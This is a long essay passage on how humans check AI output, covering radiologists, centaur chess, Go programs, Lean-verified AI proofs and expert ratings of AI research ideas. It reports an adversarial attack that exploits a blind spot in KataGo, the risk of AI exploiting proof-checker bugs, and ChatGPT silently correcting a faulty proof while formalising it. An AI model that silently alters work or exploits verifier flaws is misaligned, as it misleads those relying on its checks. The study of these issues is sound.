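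Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer seems to help people catch more of its errors, but also leads them to spoil more of its good answers. It should therefore help when the AI is often wrong and do harm when it rarely is. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect a greater benefit. In one version, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it. When the researchers pooled these results with those from a version that spread repeat readings over several weeks, the AI still made radiologists less accurate where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

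Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a wider set of such methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including making people answer first or wait for the AI's suggestion. Their participants chose healthier ingredients for meals rather than reading scans. The methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a hospital might have trouble keeping them in use.

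So far there is less evidence that training helps. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received language-model advice with serious errors planted in it for three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course did not fully protect the doctors from the errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

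Dratsch suggested showing doctors how probable each AI answer is, according to the radiologists' society RSNA. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had that information and still misused it. Moehring has proposed teaching people to combine probabilities, or training AI to focus on what doctors tend to overlook, so that its output adds more to what they already know.

Hospitals could also divide the cases instead of having a doctor and AI judge every one together. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given the mistakes radiologists make, it would be best to send most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. The calculation relies on the same panel of experts as the rest of the experiment, and no hospital trial has tested the scheme.

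The usual proposal for preventing deskilling is regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator training where that was impractical. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues recommended scheduling work with the AI off and recording separately how well doctors do with and without it, but they gave no results. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, so if AI did cause the fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

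## Chess and Go after machines passed every human

Chess and Go don't need a panel of experts to provide the right answers, as the test of radiologists on chest X-rays did. The rules are fixed, every game ends in a result that nobody can dispute, and a player who doubts a move can set up the position and play on from it. A stronger program can also be used to judge moves.

As Manheim points out, grandmasters in 1970 could have graded chess programs' moves and ranked the programs about correctly. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred did not always win. Programmers now rate programs by having them play each other. The Elo scale predicts results from the gap between two ratings. In Go, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has passed 3,900 on this scale, while the program AlphaGo Zero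 reached 5,185. At that gap, the best human would expect to win about one game in 1,600, so programmers can measure a rating that high only through games against other programs.

Games are harder for human checkers in one respect, because the person and the program see the same board. The person has no private information of the kind that seemed to help the better bail judges, so anything the person adds has to come from better judgement of the same facts.

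### From Deep Blue to drawn games

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The gap was still narrow, and for some years a person with a chess program, or engine, could beat an engine playing alone. Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, recalls that two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers in a 2005 tournament of freestyle chess, a format that lets players use any help they like.

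Eight large freestyle events took place between 2005 and 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare the teams' play with a similar number of performances by computers alone. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of mistakes.

By 2014 the advantage was smaller. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) covers the first 18 of 29 rounds in a 30-player tournament. Teams led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap at least this wide in the decisive games would still occur about one time in ten. The teams also played White, which moves first, more often than the engines did, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. They only broke even against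 a private engine running on unusually powerful computers.

The humans on these teams did little calculating. They compared the engines' evaluations when they differed, chose between moves the engines rated as equal, and decided which lines to analyse for longer. They could also trust the engines too much. In one game, Erdogan Günes had to choose between continuing an attack and trading pieces into an even endgame. Several engines gave the attack little or no advantage, so Günes traded. But the attack would have won through a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes to begin to favour the attack.

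A larger event in 2017 showed almost no difference between teams and engines. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a participant called Ozymandias calculated ratings after 20 rounds, correcting some results for accidents such as mouse slips. The leading engine was rated 2600, and the three best teams that had played most of the rounds were rated 2587 to 2589. Around nine games in ten were draws. In a later discussion, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought a team played slightly better than an engine but called the difference negligible. Thomas Zipproth, who builds opening libraries for engines, added that most wins came from errors in these libraries or against weak opponents, and that human slips could now dominate the results. Another player, Jef Kaan, disagreed and described using a hunch to pick the engine move most likely to lead to an attack.

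A human partner can weaken an engine's play, because each override may replace a good move with a worse one, and people make mistakes even when copying its moves by hand. In principle, the human could avoid this by correctly playing the engine's move every time.

Correspondence chess gives humans ideal conditions, because players have days to think about each move and may use engines. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* lists 119 draws among the 136 games of the world championship final that ran from June 2020 to October 2022. One player lost 13 of the other 17 games. Without that player's games, 4 of the remaining 120 had a winner. The new champion, Jon Edwards, won two games and drew 14, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

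In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) says that humans contributed to recent wins by thinking of the new moves and the plans, which computers checked. He says engines were weak at long-term planning when the pawns were locked in place. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example from before engines adopted neural networks. In a well-known position, engines preferred a line that kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for the engines of the time to find.

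The same article gives a pessimistic account of what came next. In the championship final, Edwards planned to make an opponent advance one pawn by three squares, and needed 37 moves of manoeuvring to bring about the first step. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules don't allow, so Edwards tried something else and the game was drawn. Edwards now sees such slow manoeuvring as perhaps the main hope left for human players. According to readers' comments under ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025), draws have become so common that organisers are testing a scoring system that rewards the player with extra material in a drawn game.

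It is hard to say exactly when humans stopped contributing. Carter thinks a human partner added nothing after 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and beat every competitor. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern's view that human-machine teams succeeded for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. The tournament results fit a gradual decline between about 2008 and the early 2020s, but they don't give a more precise date because teams in correspondence games play each other, not an engine alone. When nearly every game is a draw, it is also impossible to tell from the score whether a human is helping a little or not at all.

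A reader of Gwern's comment objected that games with limited options and full information may be a poor guide to other work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while the teams were winning.

Without an engine's help, the best human chess players are now far weaker than engines. In May 2025, McShane reported in *Man and machine* that an engine had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast games that the engine started without one of its knights.

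### Move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. The move seemed to break with long-standing Go tradition, and AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. It was one of the program's best moves, but experts grading it that day might well have rated it poorly.

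AlphaGo won the game, but winning a long game doesn't prove that any single move was good. Better evidence came later, as stronger programs appeared and professionals studied with them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo's successor. The top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said afterward that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

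Experts can resist this kind of correction for a long time. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue built a positional advantage and then took away Kasparov's chances with a subtlety that astonished grandmasters. Kasparov accused IBM of cheating and stood by the accusation for nearly 20 years.

### What players learned from the programs

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) measured how professional Go changed after AlphaGo, using more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. The Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen, and the difference measured how much worse the human move was. Players made better decisions once superhuman programs existed. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became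 more closely associated with good play, which suggests that players were doing more than memorising the programs' openings.

*Computers and chess masters* reports figures from a related study by Choi and colleagues. The quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until a strong free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones. In a natural experiment, Korean players doing military service had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

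When a program grades the moves, players who copy programs will score better whether or not they understand the game better. But the wins of KataGo and similar programs show that their moves are usually better than human ones. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* makes the same argument for grading chess moves with engines, while acknowledging that the measure is imperfect.

Playing more like a program doesn't necessarily make someone better at checking it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether experts can follow a stronger machine. They tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human chess players lacked and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

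The researchers represented an idea as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in AlphaZero's internal activity. When AlphaZero searches a position, it produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. The researchers looked for the simplest v that scored the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t

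Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity in the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which favours a v with few non-zero entries. This produced many candidate ideas. The researchers tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each one from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described those ideas too well for them to count as new.

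Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions without explanation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. They did better on eight of the 13 ideas, the same on three and worse on two.

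In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. A grandmaster who saw only the bishop move would have had little reason to prefer it. After seeing the full lines, the grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very interesting". Kahneman and Klein described a similar response in players led through a stronger player's idea.

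Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept. The study had only four participants and no comparison group. The second set of puzzles might have been easier, and the lesson may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Because AlphaZero's choice always counted as the correct answer, the study shows that experts can learn to predict a stronger machine, but it doesn't test whether they would notice when the machine was wrong.

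### A blind spot in the strongest Go programs

Another program exposed a serious weakness in superhuman Go programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could feed any position into KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's internal settings. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

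The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead, but it worked only when KataGo did little or no search. After a simple rule blocked this attack, further training produced a stronger one, in which the attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

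The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attacker was otherwise weak at Go and lost to amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would beat practically any opponent.

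Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other people have since used the method against several more programs. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, because it had trained only against KataGo. People who understood the method could adapt it to new opponents much better than the program that had found it.

The flaw has been hard to repair. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and one that they had put through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The table shows how well new attacks worked against each.

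| Version of KataGo | Type of attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Ring (another variant) | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating a position. Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-level program on a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too. The repairs helped somewhat. Each repaired version defended well against the attacks it had trained on but failed against a slightly different ring. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, and even novices can quickly learn the defence.

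People could therefore recognise the weakness easily. Yet professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited it. Players probably had few chances to see it in ordinary games. Now that they know about it, they can treat a ring as a broken-leg exception, ignoring KataGo's evaluation when one appears and trusting it otherwise. They can also confirm the flaw without relying on the attacking program, by playing out the position to see whether KataGo loses its stones.

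## Mathematical proofs that only computers have read in full

Go players could confirm KataGo's blind spot by playing out the position. Mathematicians can't test a proof that way, because no number of examples can prove a claim about infinitely many cases. They have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which became difficult when proofs started to include computer calculations too long for anyone to follow.

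The first famous case was the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. As *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes, a complete computer check of the logic came only in 2005.

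In 1998, Thomas Hales completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify all of its computer calculations. Hales then led a team that wrote out every step in a form a computer could check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the effort at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

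AI has made writing computer-checked proofs much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved on paper. Anthropic's AI wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in its language. Lean is the one mathematicians use most. The idea behind such software goes back about a century to David Hilbert. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. If line 3 is "A" and line 7 is "if A, then B", line 8 may be "B". Anyone can check such a list by comparing symbols, without knowing what A and B mean.

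Lean's rules are different but just as mechanical. Lean treats a statement as a type, which describes a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel works out the proof's type step by step and compares it with the statement. A person or an AI can use any method to find the proof, even an unreliable one, because the kernel checks the finished proof.

A user therefore has to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem. Most proofs in Lean use just three axioms, which let mathematicians treat statements that imply each other as equal, pick an object from any nonempty collection, and treat equivalent objects as the same. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so an extra one is easy to spot.

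The wording of a theorem is harder to check. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The proof then takes one line, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. Every step is correct and the theorem reads exactly like Goldbach's conjecture, but it is about odd numbers instead of primes.

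For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built three tiny files with misleading definitions or types. All three passed two separate proof-checking kernels, and only someone who read the definitions could catch the problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) points out that a theorem can also be true but empty because it carries a condition that nothing satisfies.

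Trying to prove a theorem in Lean can expose some mistakes in its wording. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel will therefore reject any attempted proof. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous, because the kernel can accept those proofs.

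### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Thousands of published results assume it is true.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code with no comments and no accompanying paper. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that just reading the code would take one person more than 13 work-years. Yet in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. They applied four tests that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for Lean code written by AI.

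**The wording.** Alpöge's final theorem uses a definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, a shared library with more than 100,000 definitions. In ordinary notation, the definition says:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The Riemann hypothesis has always excluded the negative even numbers, which are the "trivial" zeros of the zeta function, and the function has no proper value at 1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition, and volunteers read it again after the release. Neither group had to read any of the 17 million lines to check it.

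Compiling the code turns it into a proof the kernel can check, and fails if a step is missing or wrong. Large proofs require powerful hardware to compile. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof on the day of its release (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of other people did the same and got identical results.

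The code could have changed the meaning of a term somewhere in its 17 million lines, and so proved a different theorem from the one stated. To check this, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proves and found that they were the same. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

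A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Lean's developers had to fix some in August 2026, after AI systems became good at finding them. The volunteers therefore exported the proof as plain data, which can't run malicious code, and gave it to several kernels.

| Checker | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | The official one | Accepted all 175,187 files |
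| nanoda | Written separately, in the language Rust | Accepted the full proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Written separately by Mario Carneiro | Accepted every file, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | Has a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent | Accepted the full proof in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | A Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted the full proof |

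The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not handle one feature of the proof, so volunteers needed newer versions. The communities' statement lists Lean's own kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this check was still running the next morning. The delay matters little because the same kernel had already accepted every file individually.

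### What people did and what AI did

AI helped with much of the checking as well as the proof. Sutherland ran the tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude also wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner heavily supervised that work, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026).

Claude thus contributed to both the proof and one of its checkers. If con-leche had been the only checker, its agreement would resemble that of Goldman's disciple with the guru. But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and nanoda and lean4lean are older programs that other people developed. They could all be wrong only if the Riemann proof exploited a flaw they share. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

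Human experts were essential for the wording. They had written and vetted Mathlib's definitions, and they judged that these definitions matched what number theorists mean. They also chose which tests a proof should pass. None of this required them to follow the argument, so they could complete the check in one day. The check took far less effort than the work, and a longer proof would mainly have added computing time.

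### When the wording is the hard part

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory took longer to check, because Mathlib had no statement to compare it with. Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but nobody had shown that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026, that its models had done so. *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (Lausson, 2026) reports that only five physicists could read the proof at first. One was a Nobel laureate and another had helped write the official statement of the problem.

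On November 3, the committee wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it was comparing the Lean definitions and theorem with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the written one. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the committee had affirmed the Lean version by November 12, about two and a half weeks after the announcement, while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

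In their fourth statement, Douglas and colleagues explain that they found OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, a problem that no kernel could have caught. The physicists devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. On November 25 they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

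The amount of work experts must do therefore depends much more on the theorem's wording than on the length of its proof. The table below includes two more examples from Buzzard's post.

| Theorem | What someone has to read to check the wording | Who had checked it by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One short statement and Mathlib's definitions | Experts, before and after the proof appeared |
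| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | New definitions and tests for a theory Mathlib did not cover | Five physicists, who had to strengthen the tests |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library written by AI | Nobody Buzzard had met |
| Hodge conjecture (wording only, no proof) | More than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib | Proposed, but not yet part of a vetted library |

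The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the company Axiom has produced a formal proof of it. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the code states the theorem correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence because if the code defined one group on the list wrongly, the real group would probably be missing, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But the system could still prove the theorem if a definition were too broad.

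In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against rushing to translate all of mathematics into code. They think a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, but that a careless one would probably do lasting damage. A library full of definitions that nobody has read would make every theorem built on them harder to trust.

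### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Fewer than half came with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results that did, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered everything. Buzzard expects the rest of the 290 to pass the four tests, but by mid-November nobody had run the tests systematically.

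For papers without complete Lean code, somebody has to check the written argument. Three of these papers, which had no Lean code at all, have been retracted because of a sign error. AI reviewers are helping to check the others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI tool, OSVerify, that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, but experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

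An AI reviewer finding no errors in a proof is weaker evidence than a kernel accepting it. In one case from the same source, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, OSVerify found a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more reviews by OpenAI's models then found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. The mathematician Najib Idrissi asks several models to attack each promising argument, but he explains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that their errors are not independent, so their agreement doesn't count as confirmation.

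Even a complete Lean proof may not vouch for the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a small example. They wanted to show that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. Asked to turn the argument into Lean, ChatGPT silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

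Something similar happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using derivatives four orders higher. The matching Lean estimate uses derivatives five orders higher and relies on a different calculation, so it doesn't confirm the stronger estimate in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues argue that referees still have to read the written proof, even though the main theorem is secure. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

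### Truth without understanding

Many mathematicians are unhappy with proofs like Alpöge's even though they accept that the theorems are true. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised an early version of this objection in 1979, when computer scientists hoped to prove that programs worked as intended. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using it in their own work. Nobody would do this with thousands of lines of tedious logic, they said, so proofs of programs could never earn the same trust.

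De Toffoli and Duede apply a related argument to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof should give people reasons they can understand and share. A mathematician who understands a proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result, and can use its ideas on other problems. On this view, 17 million lines that nobody can follow don't serve the purpose of a proof. According to Cutts, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made much the same point a year before Alpöge's release, saying that a huge Lean file would not count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

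The reply is that mathematicians can establish that a theorem is true first and understand why later. Idrissi values understanding above solving famous problems, but thinks knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when its proof is unenlightening. People can already build on the Riemann proof without understanding it. Maier reports that volunteers combined it with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors.

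Anyone with a computer that has about 100 GB of memory can download the exported proof and run the checkers, so accepting the proof doesn't mean just taking someone's word for it. They still have to trust the software, but they can compare the results of several independent kernels, which nobody could do for a proof this large when De Millo and colleagues wrote.

A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers used AI models to find problems in the argument and told Vakil within about eight hours of the posting.

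The objection is much stronger as a complaint that a kernel's check doesn't show why a theorem holds, which of its ideas are new, or who deserves credit for the old ones. The Yang–Mills committee had to work out the credit by reading. Idrissi considers a problem unfinished until someone understands why the answer is true, and worries that nobody will do this work unless mathematicians give people time and recognition for it.

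### Finding the argument in the code

Alpöge has only begun to explain the Riemann proof. In a four-page note, Alpöge traces the strategy to Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, an idea with no obvious counterpart for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step of imitating this effect with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and admits not having mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge didn't publish a prose version drafted with Claude because it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but expects the proof to become much simpler and plans a proper write-up.

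Shortening the code is easier than explaining it. After the company Math Inc. formalised the proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, editing cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000, according to Hales. Human mathematicians had already written a readable version of that proof, but the Riemann proof has no such version.

OpenAI's October papers are easier to learn from because they contain written arguments. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) looks for the main idea behind each of their results and judges whether it is new or a combination of known ones. Some of the ideas are simple. One paper shows that a fluid pushed by an outside force can carry out any computation. The proof starts by choosing the desired flow, then defines the force as whatever makes the equations balance. The hard part is showing that this force is well behaved, and the rest of the construction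 draws on older work about computation.

That paper's Lean code, though, covers only some supporting lemmas. Readers can follow the main idea but have to check much of the argument themselves. For the Riemann hypothesis, they have a fully checked proof but only four pages of explanation.

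## Expert ratings of AI research ideas

A mathematician can check a proof with a proof assistant, but a research idea is hard to check until someone does the experiment. Researchers still have to choose what to work on, and they get poor feedback on their choices. An idea they pursue may take months to fail, and like bail judges, they seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we shouldn't expect their intuitions about promising ideas to be very reliable. This matters more now that an AI system can propose thousands of ideas for people to choose from.

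### Rating ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts rate ideas from people and from a language model without knowing which was which. Forty-nine language-technology researchers each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as reducing bias or factual errors. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts could tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones only half the time, no better than guessing.

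The 79 reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. They rated the AI's ideas slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but both differences could be due to chance.

The AI had an advantage in how its ideas were selected. It wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, about 200 of them distinct, and submitted only those it ranked highest. Each researcher submitted one idea. Most thought of it on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

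The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked whether one half agreed with the other about which ideas were in the top quarter and which were in the bottom. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For papers submitted to a major AI conference, the figure was 71.9%. Reviewers' overall scores closely followed how exciting and novel they found an idea, and had almost no relation to how feasible they thought it was.

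### Running the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher chose preferred topics, received an idea at random, spent an average of about 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiment, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments.

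| Measure | AI ideas: before | After | Change | Human ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores on all four, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance.

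Reviewers seem to have been bad at ranking both human and AI ideas. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the experiment was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation. Reviewers' average expectations were roughly right for the human ideas, at least on the first three measures, but far too high for the AI ideas.

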